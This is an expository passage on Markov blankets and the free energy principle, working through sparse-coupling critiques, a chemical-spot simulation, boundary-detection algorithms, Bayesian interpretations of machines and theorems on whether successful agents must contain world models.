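The tests so far all assume that somebody has already decided what the system is. In the mouse example, the modeller has already separated the mouse from the floor and the cheese. The free energy family is an attempt to derive this separation from physics. In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, argues that if things affect each other only through short-range forces, distant parts of a system must be conditionally independent, and that this creates a Markov blanket between an inside and an outside. He then argues that whatever lies inside a blanket will appear to model its surroundings and act on them to preserve itself. The second argument applies only to things with a blanket, so it matters whether short-range forces really produce one.

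### From a model's variables to physical dynamics

Pearl's rule for finding a blanket works on graphs without loops, but physical things usually affect each other in both directions. Friston therefore starts from an equation for how a system and its surroundings change from moment to moment:

dx = f(x) dt + noise

Here x is a list of all the variables. The flow, f(x), describes how fast and in which direction they tend to change, and the noise adds small random changes. Early versions of the theory also assume that the system has reached a steady state, in which the variables keep changing but the probability of finding them at any given values stays the same.

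Friston sorts the variables into four kinds, according to what can act on them directly:

| Kind of state | What can act on it directly |
|---|---|
| External | external, sensory and active states |
| Sensory | external, sensory and active states |
| Active | sensory, active and internal states |
| Internal | sensory, active and internal states |

The sensory and active states form the blanket, and the internal states together with their blanket form a "particle". In this scheme, external states cannot act directly on active or internal states, and internal states cannot act directly on sensory or external states. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) applies the scheme to a bacterium. The bacterium's contents are the internal states, its surface supplies the sensory states, and the protein filaments beneath the surface supply the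 active states. The names describe only positions in the scheme, so a system that has no senses can still have sensory states.

These rules, known as sparse coupling, concern direct causes, whereas a Markov blanket requires the internal and external states to be conditionally independent given the sensory and active ones. Friston claims that sparse coupling leads to the blanket. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), he adds that the rules also exclude certain circulating flows between internal and external states, and that the absence of these flows induces the blanket.

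Under Pearl's rule, the direct causal links between variables determine the Markov blanket. But if we remove loops by giving each variable a time index, the blanket includes variables from neighbouring moments, so knowing only the boundary's present state may not be enough to make the inside independent of the outside.

### Three variables at a single moment

Suppose the outdoor temperature affects the temperature of a wall, which affects the temperature of the room behind it. Let η, b and μ stand for these three temperatures, measured from their averages, and let the influence run inwards only:

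dη = −η dt + √2 dW₁

db = (η − b) dt + √2 dW₂

dμ = (b − μ) dt + √2 dW₃

The dW terms are independent noise of equal strength. Neither η nor μ appears in the other's equation, so the outside and the inside do not directly affect each other.

In the steady state, averages such as that of η × b stay constant. This average changes at the rate var(η) − 2 cov(η, b). Since var(η) is 1, the covariance must be 1/2. The same method gives the rest:

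| | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| b | 1/2 | 3/2 | 7/8 |
| μ | 1/4 | 7/8 | 15/8 |

All three variables have normal distributions, so the covariance that remains between η and μ once we know b is

cov(η, μ | b) = 1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8) / (3/2) = −1/24

This is not zero, so the wall's present temperature does not screen the room from the outdoors. The room's temperature depends on how warm the wall has been, as well as how warm it is now. Suppose the wall is at its average temperature and the room is warm. The wall was probably warmer a while ago and has since cooled, most likely because of cold weather. The warm room is therefore weak evidence that it is cold outside.

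The effect is small, a correlation of about −0.04, and it shrinks quickly as the influences weaken. Halving both couplings reduces the covariance from −1/24 to −1/288.

Now let heat flow both ways. Each temperature returns to its average at rate 2, and neighbours affect each other at rate 1:

dη = (b − 2η) dt + √2 dW₁

db = (η − 2b + μ) dt + √2 dW₂

dμ = (b − 2μ) dt + √2 dW₃

The wall's variance is now 1, its covariance with each neighbour is 1/2, and the covariance of η and μ is 1/4. The covariance of η and μ given b is therefore 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2) / 1 = 0, so the wall screens them off from each other exactly.

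Neither chain has a direct link between η and μ, yet only the symmetric chain has a blanket, so a missing link alone can't produce one. In the symmetric chain, influence runs both ways. That chain is in equilibrium, so a film of it would look the same played backwards. In the one-way chain, changes always spread inwards, so a reversed film would show them spreading outwards. Living things are not in equilibrium either, so the one-way chain, which has no blanket, is the better guide to them.

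### The dispute over sparse coupling

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, prove the same point for systems with external, sensory, active and internal states. In one of their examples, every variable decays at rate 1 and every permitted coupling has a strength of −2/3. The external and internal states don't act on each other directly, but they still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active states. Conversely, internal and external states can be conditionally independent at steady state even though they act on each other directly.

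In their reply, Friston and colleagues accept that neither condition implies the other in general. Their defence depends on a way of splitting the flow at steady state into two parts. One part pushes the system towards more probable states and so counteracts the noise. The other part, solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states, like water swirling round a basin. For a linear system, the two parts are related to the direct influences by

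J = (Q − Γ) H

J lists the direct influences, Γ the strength of the noise and Q the circulation. H is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and a zero in H means the two corresponding variables are independent given all the others. In the symmetric chain, nothing circulates and J is −H, so a missing influence always means conditional independence. In the one-way chain, Q links the outdoors to the room with a strength of 1/4, so a missing influence no longer guarantees conditional independence.

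Friston and colleagues restrict the free energy principle to systems that have both sparse coupling and a Markov blanket. They describe a type of flow that meets both conditions, in which no circulation links the external and sensory states to the active and internal ones. This fixes the mathematics, but short-range coupling alone no longer guarantees a blanket, so researchers have to check for one in each system or assume it exists.

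Some versions of the theory rule out still more of the circulation. Biehl and colleagues also point out that the four kinds of state then form a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal. Sensory states can't act directly on internal states in this chain, which makes "sensory" a doubtful name for them. Friston and colleagues answer that such chains may be everywhere in systems with short-range coupling, and give a simple cell as an example.

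In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examine the simplest candidates for having a Markov blanket, linear systems whose parts affect each other only weakly. To a first approximation, sparse coupling gives these systems a blanket. At the next level of accuracy, a dependence between inside and outside appears whenever a sensory or active state acts directly on both, unless the contributions happen to cancel. An exact blanket therefore needs finely balanced couplings or a high degree of symmetry. Aguilera and colleagues argue that such symmetry is highly unusual in living things, which take in matter and energy quite differently from how they give them out.

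Aguilera and colleagues raise a further objection that applies even when the blanket is exact. The argument for reading internal states as beliefs needs an account of how the most likely external state changes, and some versions of the theory equate this change with the average flow at the current blanket state. In the symmetric chain, the most likely outdoor temperature is half the wall's temperature, b, so it rises whenever the wall warms. But the average flow is b − 2 × (b/2), which is always zero. Later versions avoid equating the two by making the claim only about averages over many histories, which they consider uninformative about any particular system.

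Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that direct influence and conditional independence have no straightforward relationship. They show that in a linear system, a missing influence implies independence exactly when a certain sum of products, each of an entry of Q and an entry of H, is zero. For nonlinear systems, they also have to restrict the circulation between two variables, for example by requiring that it not depend on a third.

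They then argue that large systems will usually meet the linear condition. If each variable interacts with only a few others, most entries of Q and H are zero, and in a large system the few nonzero entries will rarely coincide. For instance, if two lists of 20 numbers each have five nonzero entries in random places, the chance that no position is nonzero in both is 19%. If the lists have 1,000 numbers and still only five nonzero entries each, the chance is about 97.5%.

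The argument's weak point is its assumption that the nonzero entries fall in random places. In a physical object, they belong to near neighbours. Two variables on either side of a thin boundary have the same neighbours, so their nonzero entries are most likely to coincide at the boundary, where we need them not to. The argument works much better for variables that are far apart. It also assumes that H is sparse, which already means assuming many conditional independencies. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that whether this is fair depends on what one expects real systems to be like.

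*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concludes that blankets are rare in small, low-dimensional systems like those of Aguilera and colleagues but ubiquitous in large ones, which include most physical systems. In 2022, Dalton Sakthivadivel, a mathematician who works on the free energy principle, argued that large, sparsely coupled systems have a weaker kind of blanket. The journal version of *On Bayesian Mechanics* reports a proof of a weakened form of the conjecture that all sufficiently large systems of this kind have blankets. In the weakened form, the probability of finding a blanket tends to one as the number of variables grows. This result describes what is typical of a broad class of equations, so it can't settle whether a particular cell has a blanket or whether the blanket lies at the cell's membrane.

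### Whole histories instead of single moments

The one-way chain fails because the room depends on the wall's past, so we could try conditioning on that past as well. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) rebuild the free energy principle this way in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*. They require the whole path of the internal states to be independent of the whole path of the external states, given the whole path of the blanket, and they no longer need to assume a steady state.

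To test this on the one-way chain, divide time into short steps and let η′ be the value that follows η one step later. The probability of a complete history is

p(η₀, b₀, μ₀) × ∏ p(η′ | η) p(b′ | η, b) p(μ′ | b, μ)

where the product runs over all the steps. Each step splits into three factors because the noises are independent. Suppose the starting values η₀ and μ₀ are also independent given b₀. If we know the whole path of b, what remains is

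[ p(η₀ | b₀) ∏ p(η′ | η) p(b′ | η, b) ] × [ p(μ₀ | b₀) ∏ p(μ′ | b, μ) ]

The left bracket doesn't involve μ and the right bracket doesn't involve η, so the two paths are conditionally independent and the one-way chain now passes the test. If the chain starts in its steady state, the earlier covariance of −1/24 still enters through the starting values, but their influence fades with time.

In the symmetric chain, each step has the factors

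p(η′ | η, b) p(b′ | η, b, μ) p(μ′ | b, μ)

The middle factor contains both η and μ. Its logarithm includes the term −½ημ for every unit of time, so the expression cannot be split into one factor without μ and another without η. The wall is a collider. From its path we can estimate roughly how much heat it received from both sides together, so if we learn that the room supplied more, the outdoors probably supplied less. Given the wall's complete history, past and future, the outdoor and room temperatures at any moment have a correlation of about −0.10.

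Sparse coupling is therefore enough for a blanket over paths under three further conditions:

- The noises are independent of one another.
- The starting states of the inside and the outside are independent, given the starting state of the blanket.
- The inside and the outside never both act directly on the same blanket variable.

The rules for the four kinds of state guarantee the last condition, because only the outside can act on sensory states and only the inside can act on active states. We can repair the symmetric chain in the same way by dividing the wall into an outer layer s and an inner layer a, each touching only one side.

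| Chain | Screening at a single moment | Screening over whole paths |
|---|---|---|
| One-way: η → b → μ | fails | holds |
| Symmetric: η ↔ b ↔ μ | holds | fails |
| Symmetric with two layers: η ↔ s ↔ a ↔ μ | holds | holds |

The chain that passes both tests is a wall in equilibrium, so having a blanket is no sign of agency. The condition that the two sides must not act on the same blanket variable is also easy to violate. In a noisy model of two pendulums on a shared beam, both pendulums push the beam, so if we treat the beam's motion as the blanket, the blanket is a collider, like the undivided wall.

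Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, overlook this condition. They accept that sparse coupling does not generally give a blanket at steady state and rely on paths instead. But their general equations allow both the inside and the outside to act on any boundary variable. They reason that once we know the boundary's path, we can treat it as a known force on two separate systems. This accounts for the boundary's effect on each side but omits each side's effect on the boundary, which makes the boundary's path evidence about both sides. The symmetric chain fits their equations and is a counterexample to their conclusion. Their argument does work for a special case they mention, in which the boundary divides into sensory and active parts, provided each part responds to only one side.

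### A test on self-replicating chemical spots

Researchers have mostly argued about blankets using equations with a handful of variables. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, measures how well a blanket screens the inside from the outside in something more like an organism. In the Gray–Scott model, two chemicals diffuse across a surface. The substrate flows in steadily, and the activator consumes it to make more of itself. Pearson showed in 1993 that the activator can gather into spots that grow, stretch and divide. When the surface is crowded, the spots compete for substrate and some die.

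Pearson simulated the model on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points and collected 96,315 observations of spots from 500 snapshots of a long run. He measured the inside of a spot as the average amount of activator in its core, and the outside as the average amount in a surrounding ring, slightly wider than the spot's radius. He used the flux of each chemical, meaning the net amount that diffuses across the spot's boundary, as the blanket. He then estimated how much information the inside and outside carry about each other.

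| What we already know | Remaining dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flux of both chemicals across the boundary | 0.130 |
| Concentration of both chemicals at the boundary | 0.061 |

Conditioning on a blanket should reduce the dependence between inside and outside to zero. Conditioning on the flux instead raised it by 73%, and it rose in all 20 of Pearson's random subsamples. The increase also appeared in separate runs and when he outlined the spots by a different method. A simpler test that detects only linear relationships would have missed it, because by that test the flux seems to remove about 38% of the variance that inside and outside share.

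Pearson concludes that flux is a collider. It depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides of the boundary, so conditioning on it makes the two sides dependent even if they were independent before. Conditioning instead on the concentration at the boundary, which is a state of the boundary itself, reduces the dependence by only 19%.

The test reduces the inside and the outside to a single average each. This is harmless, because summarising two things separately cannot increase the information they carry about each other, at least if the choice of regions doesn't depend on the values in them. A fuller description of the spot and its surroundings would therefore show at least as much dependence. Summarising the boundary could have affected the result, however, because Pearson reduced it to two numbers and a more detailed description might have screened the inside from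 the outside better.

He also tried a thicker boundary, made up of the flux and some averages over a band of the surrounding surface, so that the outside began beyond the band. As a control, he repeated the measurement on disks of the same size where there was no spot.

| Width of the band (grid points) | Remaining dependence for spots (nats) | Remaining dependence for empty disks (nats) |
|---|---|---|
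| 0 | 0.173 | 0.217 |
| 8 | 0.092 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.032 | about 0 |
| 24 | about 0 | about 0 |

A band about as wide as a spot's radius screens off the inside from the outside almost perfectly. This supports the view that any system with short-range interactions has Markov blankets, as long as the blankets can have some thickness. But finding a blanket doesn't help identify organisms, because patches of empty surface also have blankets, and theirs are thinner.

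The model has about two million variables, so the failure of the thin boundary can't be dismissed on the grounds that the system is too small. A stronger objection is that Pearson measured single moments, so his result does not bear on blankets over paths. A second is that his equations contain no noise, whereas Friston's argument assumes a noisy system with a steady state.

### Searching for boundaries in data

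If blankets are everywhere, we need a way to choose among them. Beck and Ramstead point out that at any moment every microscopic element has a blanket, consisting mostly of its neighbours just before and just after. The number of possible blankets grows very rapidly with the number of elements. Earlier work narrowed the choice by requiring a blanket to consist of the same elements at all times. This requirement excludes flames and waves, which move through matter, and fits organisms poorly, since they constantly replace their matter. It still allows any arbitrary stretch of an unlit fuse to count as a thing.

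Beck and Ramstead instead look for the boundaries that give the simplest accurate description of the whole system. Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Take measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature and fuel at each point on a fuse.
2. Assume that a few hidden variables drive these measurements, in three groups that stand for the environment, the boundary and the inside of an object. The environment and the inside cannot act on each other directly.
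3. Give every element a label at every moment, which states the group that drives it. An element can change its label, but it can't go from environment to inside without passing through the boundary.
4. Estimate the labels from the hidden variables, then the hidden variables from the labels, then the rules that govern both, and repeat.
5. Run the whole procedure at least ten times and keep the run with the best score. The score rewards accurate prediction and penalises complexity.

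The first of four simulations used to test the new algorithm was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older method, based on the forces between the balls, always picked out the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm usually labelled the swinging balls as the object and the resting ones as the environment, with a boundary that existed only for an instant at each collision, when a ball picked up speed. Another common solution labelled the resting balls as the boundary, the balls swinging on one side as the object, and those swinging on the other side as the environment.

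The second simulation was of a burning fuse. In the best-scoring runs, the algorithm labelled the flame as the object and the front and back edges of the burning zone as its boundary. It followed the flame along the fuse, and when one flame went out, the object disappeared. This answers critics who thought a flame could not have a Markov blanket. But some lower-scoring runs picked the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead. The internal variable mostly followed the heat released, while the environment's variable followed the flame's position.

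The third case was the Lorenz attractor, the path of a point that circles chaotically around one centre and then another. The algorithm labelled the point "object" when it was near one centre, "environment" when it was near the other, and "boundary" while it crossed between them. Since there is only one point, this boundary is a period of time and doesn't enclose anything. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading it as a transition between phases.

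In the final simulation, particles gather into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. The algorithm could use up to eleven objects and used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a compact nucleus. It distinguished the nucleus from the membrane without instructions to do so, but it also counted the nucleus as two objects, one for each stage of its development.

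These results show that the algorithm can find useful divisions, but they are weak evidence that it finds the real boundaries of things. In Newton's cradle, one common solution labels the resting balls as a boundary, and another labels them as the surroundings. Beck and Ramstead consider a label good if it helps with prediction and compression, and deny that it needs any metaphysical significance. The algorithm also assumes that the inside and the environment have no direct influence on each other, and looks for labels that fit. Because the inside and the environment may both act on the same boundary variable, a good fit does not establish that they are conditionally independent given the boundary.

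The choice of boundary can depend on purposes as well as data. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) extends the algorithm for product designers by penalizing boundaries that don't do what the designer needs. These requirements largely determine which kind of boundary the algorithm finds when the data are weak, and fully determine it when the data carry no information.

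## When internal states count as beliefs about the world

A room behind a wall and a patch of empty surface in Pearson's simulation can both have Markov blankets. The free energy principle identifies such boundaries, but its central claim is that the states inside a blanket encode beliefs about the states outside it. The argument relies on a quantity from Bayesian statistics that measures how badly a belief fits an observation.

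### Surprisal and variational free energy

Suppose an animal has a model of its surroundings in which food is present with probability 0.5, and the animal notices a smell with probability 0.8 if food is present and 0.2 if not. The overall probability of a smell is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The surprisal of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, which for the smell is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. After the smell, Bayes' rule gives food an exact posterior probability of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

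The variational free energy scores any belief q, right or wrong:

F(q) = Σ q(h) ln [ q(h) / p(h, smell) ]

Here h takes two values, food and no food, and the joint probabilities p(h, smell) are 0.4 and 0.1. If the animal ignores the smell and still gives food a probability of 0.5, the free energy is

0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.4) + 0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.1) = 0.916

The exact posterior gives 0.8 ln (0.8 / 0.4) + 0.2 ln (0.2 / 0.1) = 0.693, which is the surprisal. No belief can do better, because

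F(q) = surprisal + D(q, exact posterior)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same.

Friston and colleagues also divide free energy into two parts, complexity and inaccuracy. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and inaccuracy is how surprising the observation is on average if the belief is right.

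| Belief that food is present | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |

An animal that jumps to certainty does exactly as badly as one that ignores the smell.

Free energy is useful because surprisal is often hard to calculate. With 18 hidden yes-or-no variables, calculating the exact surprisal requires summing over 262,144 combinations. A system can instead lower the free energy by adjusting a few numbers that describe its belief.

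Changing the belief can lower the free energy only as far as the surprisal. To lower it further, the animal has to change what it observes. Suppose the animal's model gives food a 0.9 probability of being present. A smell then has a surprisal of 0.30 and the absence of a smell has one of 1.35, so an animal that acted to lower its surprisal would go where it could smell food. In active inference, a system's expectations therefore also serve as its preferences.

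### From a blanket to a belief

So far the animal has had a model and a belief by assumption. The free energy principle is meant to show that a physical system behaves as if it had them. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, give a clear version of the argument for systems whose steady state is a normal distribution:

1. The system has a Markov blanket.
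2. Each blanket state therefore has its own most likely internal state and its own probability distribution over external states.
3. A function, the synchronisation map, turns the most likely internal state into the most likely external state for the same blanket state.
4. We can therefore assign to every internal state a belief about the outside, centred on the external state that the map gives. When the internal state takes its most likely value, this belief is the exact posterior and the free energy is as low as it can be.

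The symmetric chain of outdoors, wall and room meets all these conditions. Temperatures are again measured from their averages. If the wall's temperature is b, the most likely outdoor and room temperatures are both b/2, and the outdoor temperature has a variance of 1/2. Under the synchronisation map, the most likely outdoor temperature therefore equals the most likely room temperature. When the room is 1 degree above average, we read it as believing that the outdoors is about 1 degree above average.

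The free energy is the surprisal of the wall and room temperatures together plus D, the divergence of the belief from the exact posterior. If the room's temperature is μ, then D = (μ − b/2)². The surprisal contains the same term plus a part that does not depend on the room, so both are smallest when the room is at its most likely temperature. Since that temperature already minimises the surprisal, we learn nothing more about what the room will do from the fact that it also minimises free energy.

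Friston and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their proof is "straightforward by construction" and that one can only say it looks as if the internal states infer the external ones. In simulations by Da Costa and colleagues, the average free energy fell almost steadily after an improbable blanket state. They explain that this happens simply because probable states have low free energy.

### Where the synchronisation map fails

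Da Costa and colleagues prove that the map exists exactly when any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. Suppose the wall's temperature and dampness both depend on the weather, but the room responds only to the temperature. A damp wall and a dry wall at the same temperature then give the same expected room state but different expected weather, so no function of the expected room state can recover the expected weather. The map also doesn't exist if the outdoors responds to the wall but the room does not.

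The map can exist even when some information is lost. For example, many slightly different images on the retina may produce the same activity in the visual cortex, but the map still exists if they all come from the same scene. If there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables and their couplings are random, the map exists with probability one. Aguilera and colleagues reject several other steps of the argument but accept that one can expect the map to exist for some class of systems.

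These results cover normal distributions. For nonlinear systems, Friston and colleagues need each blanket path to have its own most likely internal path. They argue only that this is plausible, because many functions between spaces of paths have this property. They also build the condition into their definition of a particle, so a system that fails it is not a particle and therefore not a counterexample. But anyone who wants to apply the theory to a cell has to show that the cell is a particle.

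### Whose belief is it?

The 2013 version of the argument assigned beliefs to the internal states and claimed that their motion could always be rewritten as a descent in free energy. This was supposed to mean that the gradient of D, the divergence between the belief and the exact posterior, must be zero, and hence that D must be zero. But a gradient that is zero everywhere only shows that D is constant with respect to the internal and active states. Biehl and colleagues construct linear systems with a blanket for which no belief allows the motion to be rewritten this way. In another system such a belief exists, but it can be arbitrarily far from the exact posterior.

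Later versions avoid this objection by using the most likely internal state, as in the four steps above. Biehl and colleagues reply that this is a different theory. The most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, so it is unclear why we should attribute the belief to the inside. The actual internal state may differ from the most likely one, and it can never predict the outside better than the blanket does.

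The symmetric chain shows how much this can matter. The table compares three ways of estimating the outdoor temperature.

| Estimate of the outdoor temperature | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always the long-run average | 0.75 |
| The room's actual temperature | 1.00 |
| The room's most likely temperature, given the wall | 0.50 |

The belief that the theory assigns to the room's actual temperature is worse than a guess that ignores the room. The best estimate is half the wall's temperature, which we can calculate without looking at the room.

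This example is unfavourable to the theory because the room's random changes are large compared with the wall's effect on it. Friston and colleagues have in mind either large particles in which random fluctuations almost average out, or responses averaged over many repetitions, as when neuroscientists average recordings from many trials. For the large particles, the actual path stays close to the most likely one. Averages over repetitions are less useful. Aguilera and colleagues compare them with the claim that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one organism will do next. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, welcome much of this critique but argue that it misinterprets surprisal and free energy, especially where their minima lie.

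Even a reliable correspondence may not be enough for a belief. In *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) list the capacity to be wrong among the accepted requirements for a representation. They also repeat the philosopher William Ramsey's warning that responding selectively to something is not the same as representing it. For example, skin darkens in the sun, but few people would call a tan a representation of the sun. Ramstead and colleagues adopt a modified fictionalism, in which the content we assign to an organism's states is a useful scientific fiction, though they argue that it still explains how living things can be about something.

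The room's actual temperature may differ from the exact posterior, which is one way the room can be wrong, but its model of how walls and weather are related is always correct because we derived that model from the real steady state. This makes it hard to describe an animal that wrongly takes a smell as a sign of food.

### Consistent interpretations

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, separate the model from the real environment. They start with a machine, which has a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. An observer who wants to interpret it supplies two things. One is a model of some hidden variable h, with the probability φ(s | h) of each input s. The other is an interpretation map ψ, which assigns a belief about h to every state of the machine. The interpretation is consistent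 if, whenever input s can take the machine from state y to state y′,

ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) / Σ ψ(h″ | y) φ(s | h″)

where the sum runs over all values h″ of the hidden variable. The right-hand side is Bayes' rule, so the new state has to stand for the belief that a perfect reasoner would reach from the old one. This version is for a hidden variable that stays fixed. Virgo and colleagues also give a version for one that changes.

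The definition refers only to the machine, so it doesn't require a Markov blanket, a steady state or any facts about the surroundings. The machine's model can be completely false, as long as the machine reasons correctly from it.

One example from Virgo and colleagues is a machine that stores a single number k, adding 1 for one kind of input and subtracting 1 for the other. Suppose the inputs are a smell and no smell, and a smell has probability 0.8 with food and 0.2 without. Each smell then multiplies the odds of food by 4, and each input without a smell divides them by 4. If the odds start even, they are 4^k to 1 at count k. The paper's own probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, work equally well, and so does a model in which food makes a smell less likely.

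| Count k | Belief in food (0.8 and 0.2) | Belief in food (0.75 and 0.25) | Belief in food (0.2 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

All three columns are consistent interpretations of the same counter, and nothing inside the counter favours one of them. Virgo and colleagues accept this, but leave open whether facts outside the counter could decide between them, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for.

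### Adding goals

A reasoner that only updates its beliefs is not yet an agent. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add outputs and a goal. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which somebody repeatedly chooses actions to collect rewards that depend on a hidden state, with only imperfect sensor readings to go on. A machine has a consistent interpretation as solving such a problem if

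- its states update as Bayes' rule requires, given the effects that its outputs have in the model, and
- in every state, its output is the best action for the belief that the state stands for.

Biehl and Virgo propose using the term "agent" for the machine together with such an interpretation. To show that such machines exist, they build one from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. Its output switches when this number passes 0.1188.

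Including goals allows even more interpretations. Suppose the smell counter outputs "dig" when its count is 2 or more and "wait" otherwise. Digging earns 1 if there is food and loses c if there is not, waiting earns nothing, and neither action affects the food or the smells. Digging is then worthwhile when the odds of food are greater than c. With a good nose (0.8 and 0.2), the odds are 4 at a count of 1 and 16 at a count of 2, so the behaviour is optimal for any c between 4 and 16. With a poorer nose (0.6 and 0.4), the odds are 1.5 and 2.25, so c must lie between those values. The same machine could therefore be interpreted as a cautious digger with strong evidence or a bolder one with weak evidence.

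### How many machines qualify

In his survey of definitions, Baltieri asks whether Bayesian interpretations also let in thermostats and other controllers. They do, and in fact every deterministic machine meets the definition by Biehl and Virgo. The following recipe always works:

1. Imagine a hidden world whose states are copies of the machine's own states.
2. Let this world follow the machine's update rule, with inputs arriving at random.
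3. Interpret each state of the machine as certainty that the world is in the matching state.
4. Set the reward to 1 for the output that the machine actually gives in that state, and 0 for any other.

Someone who is certain of this world's previous state and sees the input can be certain of its current state, so the beliefs update correctly. The outputs are optimal because the rewards are for exactly those outputs. A washing machine running through its programme therefore counts as an agent, and so does a rock modelled with one state and one output.

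This is the same problem as Dennett's lectern, which can be given beliefs and desires made up to fit what it does. Biehl and Virgo deliberately replace Dennett's comparison of predictions with a check for consistency, which makes their definition precise but drops the part of his test that excluded the lectern. Restoring that part would mean comparing interpretations by how simple they are or how well they predict, as Orseau and colleagues do, or requiring the model to resemble the real environment. Virgo and colleagues suggest that this resemblance requirement may underlie the free energy principle, with the best model being the one closest to the truth.

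The definition is very strict for noisy machines, however, because it considers only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. If the smell counter had even a one-in-a-trillion chance of subtracting 1 after a smell, counts of k + 1 and k − 1 would have to stand for the same belief, and none of the interpretations in the table would be valid. Virgo and colleagues prove that if every input can take a finite machine from any state to any other, the machine has only trivial interpretations, in which its belief never changes.

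The room behind the wall satisfies all four steps of the free energy argument. But if we divide its temperature into a finite number of bands, and the noise can carry it from any band to any other in one step, it has only trivial interpretations in the sense of Virgo and colleagues. The washing machine, by contrast, has detailed, consistent beliefs about an imaginary world whether or not it has a blanket. Real cells are noisy, so requiring exact consistency would rule out almost every interesting interpretation of them. Virgo and colleagues expect that one could write similar equations for approximate inference, but they do not know whether the free energy principle satisfies such an equation.

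### Does success require a model?

Another group of results starts from what a system achieves and concludes that it must have some kind of model. The oldest is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their regulator responds to the state of a system to keep some outcome as constant as possible. They show that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. For example, a heating controller that sees the weather might use high power on cold days, low power on mild days and none on hot days. This list of responses is the "model". It need not contain any predictions, and it doesn't distinguish two kinds of weather that call for the same setting.

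The theorem therefore proves much less than its slogan suggests. It also assumes that the regulator can see the state of the system, whereas an animal has only its senses. In 2025, Virgo, Biehl and two co-authors proved a version for embodied agents. Whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its senses. This "model" is much closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, but the observer supplies it. It may also be trivial, which is why the new theorem applies even to simple robots that do their job with no apparent model.

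A related result in control theory, the internal model principle, states that a controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances must reproduce the dynamics of those disturbances. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects this kind of model to the interpretation maps of Virgo and colleagues. The paper calls the connection somewhat surprising because a model in this sense is quite different from a model in Bayesian statistics.

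Two newer theorems assume far more about the agent and establish that it has a more substantial model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* shows that a causal graph can be recovered from an agent's optimal responses to local changes. *General agents contain world models* (2025) instead considers an agent whose policy takes a goal as input and that can fully observe the state of its environment. The paper proves that if this agent performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals, its policy encodes an accurate model of what each action leads to.

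We can infer a probability from an agent's policy. Suppose that pulling a lever rings a bell 75% of the time. We ask the agent to pull it 100 times, and let it choose in advance between two goals, "at most k rings" and "more than k rings". An agent that chooses well will aim for more than k when k is 74 and at most k when k is 75. By varying k and finding where the choice switches, we learn that the probability is about 0.75, even if the agent has never stated it or represented it as a number. The estimate is less precise if the agent sometimes chooses badly.

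We know only the digging machine's policy, so we can explain it with different combinations of beliefs and goals. This theorem avoids that ambiguity because we also know the agent's goal. *General agents contain world models* describes its result as completing a triangle. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy, and existing methods for inferring goals use a policy and a model to find the goal. The theorem uses a policy and a goal to find the model.

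The results use the word "model" in very different ways:

| Result | What the system must do | What "model" means |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy argument | Have a blanket, a steady state and a synchronisation map | A correspondence between likely internal and external states |
| Consistent interpretation | Update its states in line with Bayes' rule for some imagined world | The observer's description of that world, which may be false |
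| Good regulator theorem | Keep an outcome as constant as possible in the simplest way | A fixed response to each state of the system |
| Good regulator theorem for embodied agents | Succeed at a regulation task | Beliefs that an observer can attribute, perhaps trivial |
| *Robust agents learn causal world models* | Respond optimally to all mixtures of local changes | A causal graph and probabilities that we can recover from its policies |
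| *General agents contain world models* | Come close to the best performance on many different goals | Probabilities of what each action leads to, which we can recover from its policy |

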